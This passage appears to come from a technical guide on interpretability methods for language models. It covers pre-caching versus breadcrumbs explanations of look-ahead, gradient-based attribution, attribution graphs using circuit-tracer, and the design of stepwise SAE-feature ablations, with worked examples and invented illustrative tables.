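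They then trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares do not affect which moves are legal next, yet the model still represents who occupies them. The team estimated how much each part of the gradient had contributed to representing these squares. The contribution of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both had positive contributions. Circuit sharing appeared to contribute the most.

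Wu and colleagues provide a clear case of pre-caching. Their model received a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the current one, but at occasional positions it had to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by 10, take the sine of each result, and add the sines. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer model, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. Ordinary training led to this solution even when only 1% of positions required a sum. The loss was then 0.096, compared with 1.10 when pre-caching was blocked and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

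### How much pre-caching language models need

Pre-caching also matters for ordinary language, but estimates of how much differ. Rofin and colleagues trained small four-layer models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 3.29 nats per token with pre-caching blocked, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training. On a geometric average, the restricted model therefore gave the correct token a little less than half the probability that the ordinary model gave it. Blocking pre-caching had little effect on features for parts of speech and grammatical relations, but it had more effect on a feature for a token's position in the original story, at least in the middle layers.

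Wu and colleagues found a much smaller gap for GPT-2, with a loss of 3.40 when they blocked pre-caching and 3.28 when they didn't. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the model got about 94% of the benefit of earlier text without any incentive to prepare for later tokens.

The two gaps, 0.76 and 0.12 nats, are not directly comparable because the models, the texts and the methods of blocking pre-caching differ. Wu and colleagues cut the gradient at the earlier hidden states, so later losses could still train the weights that turn those states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting it after the keys and values, which removes that training signal too. A model trained this way may be poor at using earlier tokens at all, even when they already contain useful information. Part of the 0.76-nat gap may therefore be unrelated to pre-caching in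 Wu and colleagues' sense.

Wu and colleagues also trained models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models had already been trained normally before the team blocked pre-caching, so the larger gaps may partly reflect how much the larger models had to unlearn in a short training run.

Preparing for later tokens could make a model worse at predicting the next one, because both tasks use the same activations. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this with an architecture that processes each token twice. The first pass stores keys and values for the long term, and the second makes the prediction and leaves only temporary entries in the cache. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes, by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and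 0.068 nats at 1.7 billion.

The design also gives the model more computation per token, so Monea and colleagues built a control that used the same amount of computation without separating the two tasks. The separated model beat this control by only 0.019 to 0.021 nats, with no clear trend across model sizes. By this comparison, the two tasks compete, but this hurts performance only slightly, and the overall gain grows with model size because of the extra computation.

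Rofin and colleagues also use these training results to derive Q as an approximation to the ratio between pre-caching and direct learning in the gradient that acts on a feature. The derivation assumes that the trained model fits its data perfectly and that removing a feature is a small enough change for a linear approximation to hold. It also applies only near the end of training. A high Q therefore doesn't prove that the feature originally developed through pre-caching, and Q doesn't measure circuit sharing.

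### Reading later tokens from one hidden state

If a model prepares for later tokens, its hidden states should contain information about them. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such information in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at the end of text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" and inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt. If the model then continues with "New York City", the hidden state must contain information about more than the next token.

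With a prompt trained for this purpose, the model's prediction for the second token ("York") matched the original in more than 48% of cases. A baseline that predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from a large collection of text, reached 20.1%. But the model also received the correct first token, "New", and it can probably use that token better than a table of counts can. The same trained prompt without the inserted hidden state would have been a stronger baseline. The test also covered only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are likely to be easier than average.

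More recent work suggests that this kind of look-ahead is short and depends on the text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested it in written-out reasoning. A probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but hidden states generally contained little information about the rest of the reasoning. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used the *Future Lens* method at the point where a model chooses between "a" and "an". The probe did much better there than at randomly chosen tokens, and at best its top five guesses included the word after the article in about 90% of cases.

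A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes, or that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's later tokens, but the task requires no planning.

Wu and colleagues propose the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which explains look-ahead without requiring pre-caching. It holds that the features that best predict the next token are also the most useful for later tokens. In the Madison Square Garden example, a feature for New York City would help predict "New" and then "York". The small gap in GPT-2 supports this explanation. The sine task shows that models can learn pre-caching when a task requires it, and the Pythia results suggest that pre-caching may matter more in larger models.

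Rofin and colleagues tested the two explanations on individual features in Gemma. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the residual stream at layer 15, and measured how closely each SAE feature's direction matched the directions the maps used most. If pre-caching explains look-ahead, features with a high Q should match best. The correlation between Q and closeness of match was negative for every map, so features with a low Q tended to match better. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

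The result counts against the idea that look-ahead comes mainly from pre-cached features, but less strongly than they suggest. The maps pass their results through the model's own output layer, and neighbouring tokens often share a topic, so the maps may favour features that strongly affect the next token. Those features have a low Q almost by definition, because Q has the immediate effect in its denominator. Correlating the match with the later effects alone, D₂ + … + Dₘ, would avoid this problem.

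A feature can also matter for later tokens without predicting any of them on its own. In the artificial task, the model needs the information that the previous token was "A" to solve the task, but that information alone doesn't identify the answer. The same may be true of features that represent a program's structure. This would reconcile the negative correlation with the finding that blocking pre-caching harms a model, since the stored information may be useful only when combined with what comes later.

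### Delay and change of role

Q measures how an ablation's effect is spread over the following tokens, which is different from how a feature's role changes between steps. Three invented features illustrate the difference, with effects in nats:

| Feature | Removed at step 1, effect at step 1 | Removed at step 1, effect at step 5 | Removed at step 5, effect at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
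| F | 0.40 | 0 | 0.02 |
| G | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

If steps 1 and 5 are the only ones affected, Q after an ablation at step 1 is 0 for E and F and 30 for G. E's role, defined as its effect on the prediction at the step where it is removed, is the same at both steps, while F loses nearly all of its effect. Q is 0 for both because it doesn't use the last column. G has a high Q even though its role is equally small at both steps. A high Q is therefore a good reason to measure a feature's effect on later tokens, but a feature's role can change even when Q is low.

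Features that become active again are especially easy to misjudge. A feature for French may be active at every token of a French answer, but the test removes it at only one. The later effects, and therefore Q, may then be close to zero even if removing the feature at every token would change the answer completely.

Q also depends on how many later tokens the experimenter includes. If removing a feature has an effect of 2% of D₁ on every later token, Q is 0.18 over ten tokens and 1.98 over a hundred. Reporting D₁, D₂ and the rest separately avoids this problem and shows where the effect occurs. A feature that affects only the closing bracket eight tokens later can have the same Q as one with a small effect on every token. With a ten-token window, the test would miss an effect on a bracket that closes forty tokens later.

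The choice of text matters too. Rofin and colleagues tested each feature where it was most active in existing passages, rather than in the model's own answers. For a "rabbit" feature, those passages are probably about rabbits, rather than couplets in which the model is preparing a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features involved in planning a word appear to represent the word in general, not only when the model is planning to use it. A "rabbit" feature could therefore have a low Q in passages that mention rabbits but a high Q at the end of a line of verse. Because the text is fixed, Q also leaves out any effect that ablation would have by changing the tokens the model generates.

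## Finding candidate features for each step

Rofin and colleagues removed each feature only where it was most active. Testing whether roles change requires removing features at many steps of many answers. Removing each of 16,000 features in one layer separately, at 50 steps for each of 200 prompts, takes 160 million forward passes.

Most of these passes are unnecessary, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* on the order of 100 active features per token position. At that rate, ablating only the active features takes 1 million passes. If a pass that uses the cache takes a millisecond, the full test would take 44 hours and the reduced one 17 minutes. An experimenter studying one layer of a small model may therefore not need a shortlist.

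Ablating 100 active features in each of 26 layers at every step would take 26 million passes. To find out which prompt features affect later steps through the cache, an experimenter also has to ablate features at the prompt positions. For a 200-token prompt, that means 20,000 ablations per layer, each followed by a rerun of the text after the ablated position. It therefore makes sense to estimate every feature's effect with a method that takes little compute, and confirm only the largest estimates by ablation.

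### Estimating effects from gradients

The usual estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a feature's activation by a gradient. Let M be a number computed from the prediction at step t, such as the logit difference between the token the model wrote and the runner-up. Ablating feature i changes the residual stream from h to h − aᵢdᵢ. If the change is small, then

M(h − aᵢdᵢ) − M(h) ≈ −aᵢ (dᵢ · ∇ₕM)

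The gradient ∇ₕM measures how quickly M responds to a small change in h. One backward pass computes it at every layer and position, and each feature then needs only a dot product. If a feature has an activation of 6 and a dot product of 0.05, ablating it lowers M by an estimated 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation for connections between attention heads and other components, but replaces activations with those from a second prompt instead of with zero.

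The backward pass from step t also reaches earlier positions, so it estimates how features active at step 1 influence step t through the cache. Each backward pass covers all layers, so 200 fixed texts with 50 steps each require 200 forward passes and 10,000 backward passes.

Estimating only each feature's role at its own step takes even fewer passes. The experimenter can sum M over all steps and run one backward pass per text, but must stop the gradient wherever a position uses another position's keys and values. Otherwise, the estimates would mix a feature's effect on its own step with its effects on later ones. Wu and colleagues stopped gradients in a similar way to block pre-caching.

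KL divergence can't serve as M here. It is never negative and equals zero when nothing is ablated, so the unablated run is its minimum. The gradient there is zero, which would make the estimate for every feature zero. Experimenters who plan to report KL divergence therefore need another measure to shortlist features, and a logit difference between two tokens will miss features that only shift probability among other tokens.

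### Where the estimate fails

The approximation assumes that M keeps changing at the same rate as the feature's activation falls to zero. Suppose the correct token has only one serious rival and leads it by 8 logits, and one feature adds 10 logits to that lead. Without the feature, the correct token would trail by 2 logits, and its log-probability would fall by 2.13 nats. But at a lead of 8 logits, the token's probability is 0.9997, and changing the lead by one logit barely changes its log-probability. The gradient estimate is therefore a fall of 0.003 nats, about 630 times too small.

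Using the logit difference as M fixes this example, because logits come before the softmax. The same problem can still occur inside the model, for instance in an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one position and would change only after a large intervention. The estimate can also be too large if another component compensates for the missing feature.

Integrated gradients reduce the first problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the full activation and zero:

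M(h − aᵢdᵢ) − M(h) ≈ −aᵢ · (1/K) Σₖ dᵢ · ∇ₕM(h − αₖaᵢdᵢ)

The K values of αₖ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. In the example, five points give an estimated fall of 2.11 nats, close to the true 2.13. This method also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero only at the starting point.

But following a separate path for each feature takes K forward and backward passes per feature, which is more compute than ablating it directly. Shrinking all the features at a position together takes less, because the same gradients can be used for all of them. Those gradients come from a model in which the other features are weaker too, so the result no longer estimates the effect of removing one feature alone. For one layer, ten points, 50 steps and 200 texts, this method takes 100,000 forward and backward passes. Since a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, the method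 still takes about a third of the compute needed to ablate each of the 100 active features at each step.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient estimates as "faster but lower-quality" than ablation. An experimenter can check how often the estimates miss an effect by ablating a random sample of the active feature-step pairs left off the shortlist. If none of 300 sampled pairs has an effect above the chosen threshold, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the remaining pairs do. With a million pairs, that still allows for nearly 10,000 missed effects, so a shortlist can support claims about the features on it but can't show that no others matter.

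### Tracing one token back through features

A gradient score shows that a feature matters to a prediction but not which other features it works through. An attribution graph adds this information for one output token. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part (the MLP), which processes each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They build the graph in four stages:

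1. They run the original model on the text and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors, the active features and the errors that the transcoder makes.
2. They build a replacement model for this text alone, which uses the features instead of the MLPs, adds the errors back, and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. Its output matches the original exactly.
3. They compute how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
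4. They prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution from feature s to feature t is

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛwₛ→ₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛ→ₜ adds up every linear path from what s writes to what t reads. One backward pass from t gives the contributions of all earlier nodes. A feature's total influence on the output includes the paths that pass through other features.

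For example, an 18-layer research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", which is one token in its vocabulary. The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and then to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it mainly affects where the model attends.

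Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. To check the influence scores, the team ablated features in the original model. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect of ablation on the output much better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the activation of the second. Influence is good enough for making a shortlist, but some features with low influence will have large effects.

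The paper is frank about when the graphs fail:

- The graphs don't explain attention. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The researchers found many cases in which this made the graphs "essentially useless".
- The transcoder's errors appear as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes at the obfuscated words were errors.
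- The graphs leave out inactive features, even though the model may answer a question only because other features have suppressed a "can't answer" feature.
- The replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

Holding attention fixed is a particular problem for later steps. For example, a graph would leave out how Hanna and Ameisen's "near end of line" features appear to direct attention to the rhyme. Newer tools address this problem, including one from the group OpenMOSS that Neuronpedia announced in 2026, which adds attention to the graphs.

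### One graph per generated token

A graph explains one prediction, so an answer of 50 tokens needs 50 graphs. The experimenter keeps the answer fixed and supplies the prompt and all earlier answer tokens at each step. The number of active features grows with the length of this input. With 100 active features per position, a 100-token prompt gives 10,000 features at step 1 and nearly 15,000 at step 50. The table of contributions for step 50 then has about 220 million entries.

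If each feature needs a backward pass, the 50 graphs require about 620,000 passes per answer, or roughly 125 million for 200 answers. That is nearly as many passes as the exhaustive ablation test at the start of this section requires, although software can process many of the backward passes together.

Much of this work is repeated, because the contributions among earlier features are the same in every graph. Storing them would reduce the total to about 15,000 backward passes per answer. Circuit-tracer, an open-source library that builds these graphs, takes one prompt at a time, so reusing results would require extra programming. Users can, however, limit the number of features it traces. It is simpler to build graphs only for selected steps, as Lindsey and colleagues did for "like" and "rabbit" in their couplet.

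Influence scores from different graphs are hard to compare because the method rescales the contributions to each node so that they add up to 1. A feature with an influence of 0.1 at both step 1 and step 20 could therefore affect the prediction much more at one step than at the other. The scores can rank candidates within a step, but measuring a change of role between steps requires ablation.

Individual features may also be too narrow to follow from one step to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Researchers often group related features by hand for this reason. A shortlist of single features can change between steps even when the new features have the same causal role as the old ones.

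### Intervening during generation with circuit-tracer

The library can also set features to new values, with or without a graph. The user specifies a layer, a position, a feature and its new value, and the library returns the resulting logits and feature activations. This is enough to measure a feature's role at any step of a fixed answer.

The library can also keep an intervention active while the model generates several tokens, using the key-value cache to save time. Hanna and colleagues demonstrate this on Gemma-2-2B with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The model normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set a group of features for Spanish to −2 times their original values, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

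Unlike an ordinary ablation, this intervention pushes the features below zero and acts on every position except the start marker, including the prompt. The English continuation could therefore have come from the cache, the later interventions, or English words the model had already written.

The library comes with transcoders for small open models, including Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

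### Lining up steps in different answers

To combine scores from 200 answers, an experimenter has to decide which steps in different answers correspond. Suppose a feature has an effect of 0.3 nats only at the closing bracket, which comes at step 6 in one answer, step 9 in another and step 14 in a third. Averaging these three answers by step number gives 0.1 nats at each of those steps, which looks like a weak effect that comes and goes. Aligning the answers at the bracket before averaging gives the correct effect of 0.3 nats at the bracket.

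| Method | Suitable for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Token index (step 1, step 2 and so on) | Answers with a fixed format, such as three-digit sums | The same step can have a different function in each answer |
| Distance from an event (two tokens before a line break) | Brackets, line endings, restarts and final answers | Answers without the event drop out, and nearby events overlap |
| Labelled span (the subject, the date, the conclusion) | Answers with the same parts in different words | Someone has to define and apply the labels |

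When steps are defined by token index, only long answers reach the later steps. A feature that matters more in long answers at every step might therefore appear to become more important by step 200. Comparing steps 1 and 200 only in answers that reach step 200 avoids this problem.

Haklay and colleagues developed the third method for prompts. They define a schema, which is an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole text. For example, "war" is labelled as the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and "Black Plague" can have the same label in a similar sentence even though it is longer. They add up the scores within each span and then average these sums over the examples. A language model can write and apply the schema, and it does this better when it is also given the tokens that had the largest gradients in the model under study.

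Haklay and colleagues used schemas to test what researchers lose by ignoring position. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each connection between components separately at each position. It also estimates the effect of changing the key, value or query at a single position, so it includes the influence on attention that the original attribution graphs omit.

Adding up a connection's scores over positions causes two errors. First, positive and negative scores can cancel, so a connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. Second, a connection with a large score at a single position can rank below one with small scores everywhere. The team compared rankings with and without each error in GPT-2 small, on a task about which person in a sentence receives an object. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared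 with 3.9% between different samples of the data. The second error changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

The team then tested how well circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's predictions on three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. On one task, GPT-2 small had to complete a year so that it came after a given one. There, position-aware circuits did as well as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some of this difference follows from the definition, because a circuit that ignores position must include a connection at every position even if it matters at only one. In general, automatic schemas that used the gradient information did about as well as schemas written by people.

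These experiments concern positions in a prompt and a single predicted token, so they don't show that components change roles during generation. But effects can cancel across generation steps in the same way. If a feature raises M by 0.3 at step 2 and lowers it by 0.3 at step 8, ranking features by their total effect over the answer would leave it off the shortlist. Experimenters should rank features separately at each step or span, combine the lists, and test every listed feature at every step.

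Long spans can hide the same problem. In the task about years, the schema written without gradient information put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. The coarser schema gave less accurate circuits at small sizes but did better at larger ones. Schemas also require the same parts in the same order, so distance from the conclusion is probably the better choice when some answers begin with the conclusion and others end with it.

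### Crediting tokens in long answers

Even gradient scores take a lot of compute when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens. Two recent methods handle long outputs, but they assign credit to tokens in the text rather than to features inside the model. They can help an experimenter choose which steps to examine, but they can't identify the candidate features.

Finding candidate features is difficult because most credit for an answer goes to the text just before it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, tested an existing method of assigning credit on Qwen-3 8B, using questions whose evidence was scattered through a long text. When the model answered directly, 26% of the evidence tokens ranked in the top tenth of input tokens by credit. When it reasoned first, 9% did, because over 90% of the credit went to the reasoning.

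Their method, FlashTrace, passes this credit further back. It first credits the tokens that contributed to the final answer, then treats the credited reasoning tokens as a new target and traces their sources. It can also handle a whole span of target tokens at once, because what an attention head copies from a source token depends on the source, and the target determines only its weight. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights over the span and do the computationally intensive calculation once per source. The table compares it with IFR, the fastest earlier method in the study.

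| Measure | FlashTrace | IFR |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a span of 5,000 tokens | Under 20 seconds | Over 38 minutes |
| Evidence recovered, tracking variables | 51–76% | 14–25% |
| Evidence recovered, finding facts in a long text | 8–56% | 1–58% |
| Deletion score on mathematics problems (lower is better) | 0.348 | 0.354 |
| Deletion score on multi-step questions (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.146 |

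The deletion score measures how much probability the original output keeps as the experimenter removes tokens, starting with the most credited. The gains on this score are modest, and IFR recovered more evidence in one of the six fact-finding tests. The gain in speed is much larger, but the approximation loses some accuracy. A version that traced every token separately took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72 and had a slightly better (lower) deletion score on the multi-step questions, 0.116 against 0.128.

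Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, also trace contributions through generated text. Each node in their graphs is a token or, in their experiments, a sentence, rather than a transcoder feature. An existing method scores how much each earlier sentence contributed to each generated one. They set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and combine the direct and indirect paths from the prompt to the answer. Their deletion scores improved by 11% on average on two sets of questions and by 16% on mathematics problems, compared with methods that count only direct contributions.

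They also report an average gain of 40% in coverage, the share of necessary prompt sentences that receive at least half the credit they would get if it were split equally among the necessary sentences. Coverage is a weak test because a method that gave every prompt sentence the same credit would score perfectly unless the irrelevant sentences outnumbered the necessary ones. The deletion scores are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz present their graph as a simplified account of influence, not a direct reading of the model's computation. Pan and colleagues say the method requires too much computation for long texts.

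If FlashTrace attributes most of a verdict to 40 of 2,000 reasoning tokens, an experimenter can start by computing feature scores at those 40 positions. A position with a low FlashTrace score may still matter, because FlashTrace treats the model's attention weights as fixed. Its scores reflect what later positions copied from a token, but not how the token changed where those positions attended.

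## Running a stepwise ablation

Gradients, attribution graphs and token scores can only suggest which features matter at which steps. Confirming this requires removing the features and measuring the effect. A stepwise ablation uses half of the prompts to pick a set of features for each step, then removes each set separately at every step on the other half. If roles change during the answer, each set should do the most damage at the step it came from, but if roles are stable, the step a set came from shouldn't matter.

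The procedure has five stages:

1. Fix the behaviour to study and store the untouched model's answers.
2. Choose the steps and align them across answers.
3. Select a feature set for each step, using half of the prompts.
4. On the other half, ablate every set at every step.
5. Compare the effects with one another and with those of random sets.

### Fixing the answers and the steps

The behaviour, such as adding three-digit numbers or writing rhyming couplets, should be narrow enough that the answers have comparable parts. The untouched model answers each prompt once, and the experimenter stores the output tokens and the random seed. Storing only the text is not enough, because turning it back into tokens can split it differently. The seed is useful later for free generation. If the study covers only correct answers, the experimenter should drop the others before running any ablation, and the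 results then apply only to prompts that the model answers correctly.

A useful check before ablating anything is to feed the stored answers back through the model with the ablation code running but no features selected. The predictions should match the originals, apart from small rounding differences. An ablation effect no larger than those differences can't be distinguished from rounding error.

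Steps can be lined up by token index for sums that the model writes one digit per token, but couplets need an event such as the line break. Three steps are reasonable for a first test, because the number of set-and-step combinations grows with the square of the number of steps.

An ablation at step 2 or 3 changes one position, so the ablation at step 1 should change only the last prompt position. Removing a feature at every position of a 200-token prompt could make step 1 look more sensitive just because the intervention is larger.

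Zero is the natural replacement value for an SAE feature, but there is an alternative for open-ended answers. In an appendix to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun ablates connections between components by running the model with padding tokens in place of its answer, storing the activations, and inserting them when the model processes the real answer. Applied to a feature, this method would remove only what the generated text had contributed to the feature's activation, so it would test something narrower than whether the feature matters at all.

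### Choosing features on half the prompts

At each step, the experimenter ablates the shortlisted features one at a time, averages each feature's effect over the prompts in the selection half, and keeps the k features with the largest averages. The sets should all be the same size, since ablating a larger set will usually do more damage. A feature can belong to more than one set, and it is worth reporting how many features any two sets share.

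Using separate halves matters because picking the largest of many noisy measurements favours features whose effects were overestimated. Suppose 100 features each have a true effect of 0.10 nats at every step, and the measured averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five features that look strongest at step 1 will average about 0.20 nats at that step and 0.10 nats at steps 2 and 3. They appear twice as important at step 1, although no feature's role has changed. On new prompts, the same five features average 0.10 nats at all three steps.

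Prompts that share a template or a first line should go into the same half, because otherwise the test prompts are not really new. However, a feature that responds to one particular sum or rhyme word will then be inactive on most test prompts, so the procedure favours features that the model uses throughout the task. Someone studying a specific word, such as "rabbit", should build a set of prompts around it and split that set.

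### Ablating every set at every step

On the test half, the experimenter feeds the model the stored answer up to the chosen step, subtracts the combined contribution of a set of features at that position, and records the new prediction. The experimenter does not ablate the cache from earlier steps, so each entry measures a causal role as defined earlier.

Each entry also needs a random comparison, like the matched sets that Hoang and colleagues removed. Cho and colleagues chose control features whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. A stepwise test should also require the random features to be active at the step being tested. Otherwise, ablating many of the controls will remove nothing, and almost any selected set will seem to have an unusually large effect.

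The test takes little compute by the standards of this field. With 200 prompts, 100 active features per step and three steps, selection takes 30,000 passes. Testing three selected sets, each with 20 random sets, takes another 18,900. At a millisecond per pass, the two stages take under a minute in total for one layer.

The following figures are invented. Each entry is the average drop in log-probability, in nats, of the token the unablated model generated at that step.

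| Set removed | Ablated at step 1 | Ablated at step 2 | Ablated at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, chosen at step 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Set 2, chosen at step 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Set 3, chosen at step 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Random sets | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A fall of 2.0 nats divides the token's probability by about 7.4, while a fall of 0.1 nats lowers it by about 10%. Set 1 is therefore specific to step 1. Ablating it does far more damage at that step than at any other, and ablating either of the other two sets at step 1 does hardly more damage than ablating random features.

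The first row alone would not justify this conclusion, because the predicted token changes from step to step. Removing set 1 might have little effect at steps 2 and 3 only because the tokens there are nearly certain under any ablation. The columns, which each hold the predicted token fixed, rule this out, since removing set 2 or set 3 lowers those same tokens' probabilities considerably.

Ablating either set 2 or set 3 does damage at both steps 2 and 3. After subtracting the random baseline, ablating set 3 does half as much damage at step 2 as ablating set 2 (0.7 nats against 1.4), and ablating set 2 does about half as much at step 3 as ablating set 3 (0.8 against 1.5). If the steps were the three digits of a sum, features for the units column could produce this pattern by supplying a carry at step 2 and a digit at step 3. The sets might also share some features, or contain different features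 that support the same computation. Listing the shared features and ablating only the features unique to each set would help distinguish these explanations.

A single number can summarise how far two sets differ in timing. With E₂₃ for the effect of set 2 at step 3, and so on, the contrast for sets 2 and 3 is

D = (E₂₂ − E₂₃) − (E₃₂ − E₃₃) = (1.5 − 0.9) − (0.8 − 1.6) = 1.4 nats

For sets 1 and 2 at steps 1 and 2, D is 3.0 nats. D is zero if both sets' effects rise or fall by the same number of nats between the steps. But D can also be positive when the sets differ only in strength. If one set's effects are 2.0 and 0.5 nats and another's are 1.0 and 0.25, the first is twice as strong at both steps, and D is 0.75. It is safer to also require a crossover, where each set does more damage than the other at its own step. Sets 2 and 3 meet this requirement.

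### What stable roles would look like

If the features had the same role throughout, the three sets would be largely interchangeable. The table might then look like this (again with invented figures):

| Set removed | Ablated at step 1 | Ablated at step 2 | Ablated at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, chosen at step 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Set 2, chosen at step 2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Set 3, chosen at step 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
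| Random sets | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The effects still differ between steps because some tokens are easier to disturb than others. But within each column, the effect is almost the same whichever set the experimenter removes. D for sets 1 and 2 is 0.1 nats.

The sets would probably share most of their features too, but not necessarily. If fifty features have nearly equal effects at every step, measurement noise determines which five enter each set, so the sets may have little in common even though nothing changes during the answer. This is a good reason to compare the sets' effects on new prompts before drawing conclusions from changes in their membership.

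### Inactive features and active features without effect

A low entry in the table has at least two possible causes. Set 1's average effect of 0.3 nats at step 2 could mean that its features are active on every prompt at that step but have little effect. It could also mean that they are active on only one prompt in ten, where removing them has an effect of 3 nats.

To separate these cases, the experimenter should report three figures for each feature at each step: the share of prompts on which it is active, its average activation on those prompts, and the average effect of removing it on those prompts. Prompts on which the feature is inactive provide no information about how the rest of the model would use it.

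If a feature is inactive at a later step, the experimenter can use the circuit-tracer library to set it to its value from step 1 and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the later step could still use the feature, and the feature's role ended because it switched off. If the prediction doesn't change, the later computation may no longer respond to the feature. This test shows only what the model could do with the feature, because the feature was inactive at that step in the original run.

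A feature that is active but has no measurable effect calls for more detective work, because several explanations are possible:

- The token is nearly certain, so its probability hardly moves. The logit difference may still change, and other sets will also have small effects at that step.
- Other features make up for the loss, as Cho and colleagues suspected in one family of SAEs. Removing the suspected substitutes together would test this. If two features have effects of 0.05 nats each alone and 1.2 nats together, each can stand in for the other.
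- The feature acts on later steps through the cache. Measuring later predictions on the same fixed text would detect this.
- Nothing at this step or later depends on the feature.

The second possibility also affects which features are selected. If two features can replace each other, removing either one alone has little effect, so a rule based on single ablations will leave both out of every set.

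Effects on later steps need a random comparison as much as immediate effects do. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed everything at one position except the circuit behind that position's prediction, then compared this with keeping a random set instead. Keeping the circuit helped the prediction at that position, but predictions of later tokens worsened about as much as with the random set. The median ratio between the two amounts of later damage stayed between 0.98 and 0.99 from 16 to 512 tokens away. Without the random comparison, the later damage could have looked like evidence that the removed material mainly helped later predictions.

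### Features that promote different tokens

The table of sets and steps shows how much an ablation lowers the model's score for the token it wrote. It doesn't show whether a feature promotes the same word at every step or a different one each time. To determine this, the experimenter needs the change in every logit.

Hoang and colleagues compared logit changes across prompts using a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, which can easily be adapted to compare them across generation steps. They scale each vector of logit changes, Δ, to length 1 and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. An average near 1 means that removing the feature moves the logits in nearly the same direction each time. They analyse a value-like feature only if it is active in at least eight contexts.

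For a stepwise test, the experimenter can compute this average three times: among prompts at one step, among prompts at another step, and between the two steps. Three invented features show why all three numbers are necessary:

| Feature | Similarity within step 1 | Similarity within step 3 | Similarity between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| J | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| K | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

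H promotes much the same tokens at steps 1 and 3. J promotes a different group of tokens at each step, so its role changes in this sense. K's effects are as dissimilar between steps as J's, but they vary just as much between prompts within a step, so the low similarity between steps is not evidence that K changes during generation.

Cases like K are probably common, since the effects of pointer-like features varied so much in the same study. The effects of features tied to stable facts were more often confined to a few directions, but seldom to a single one. If K is a copying feature, a better measure is the logit of whichever word the model should copy at that step.

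A strongly negative similarity between steps would be more striking, since it would mean that the feature promotes tokens at one step that it suppresses at the other. The sign of a logit change is easy to get wrong. If a token's logit rises when the feature is removed, the feature was suppressing that token.

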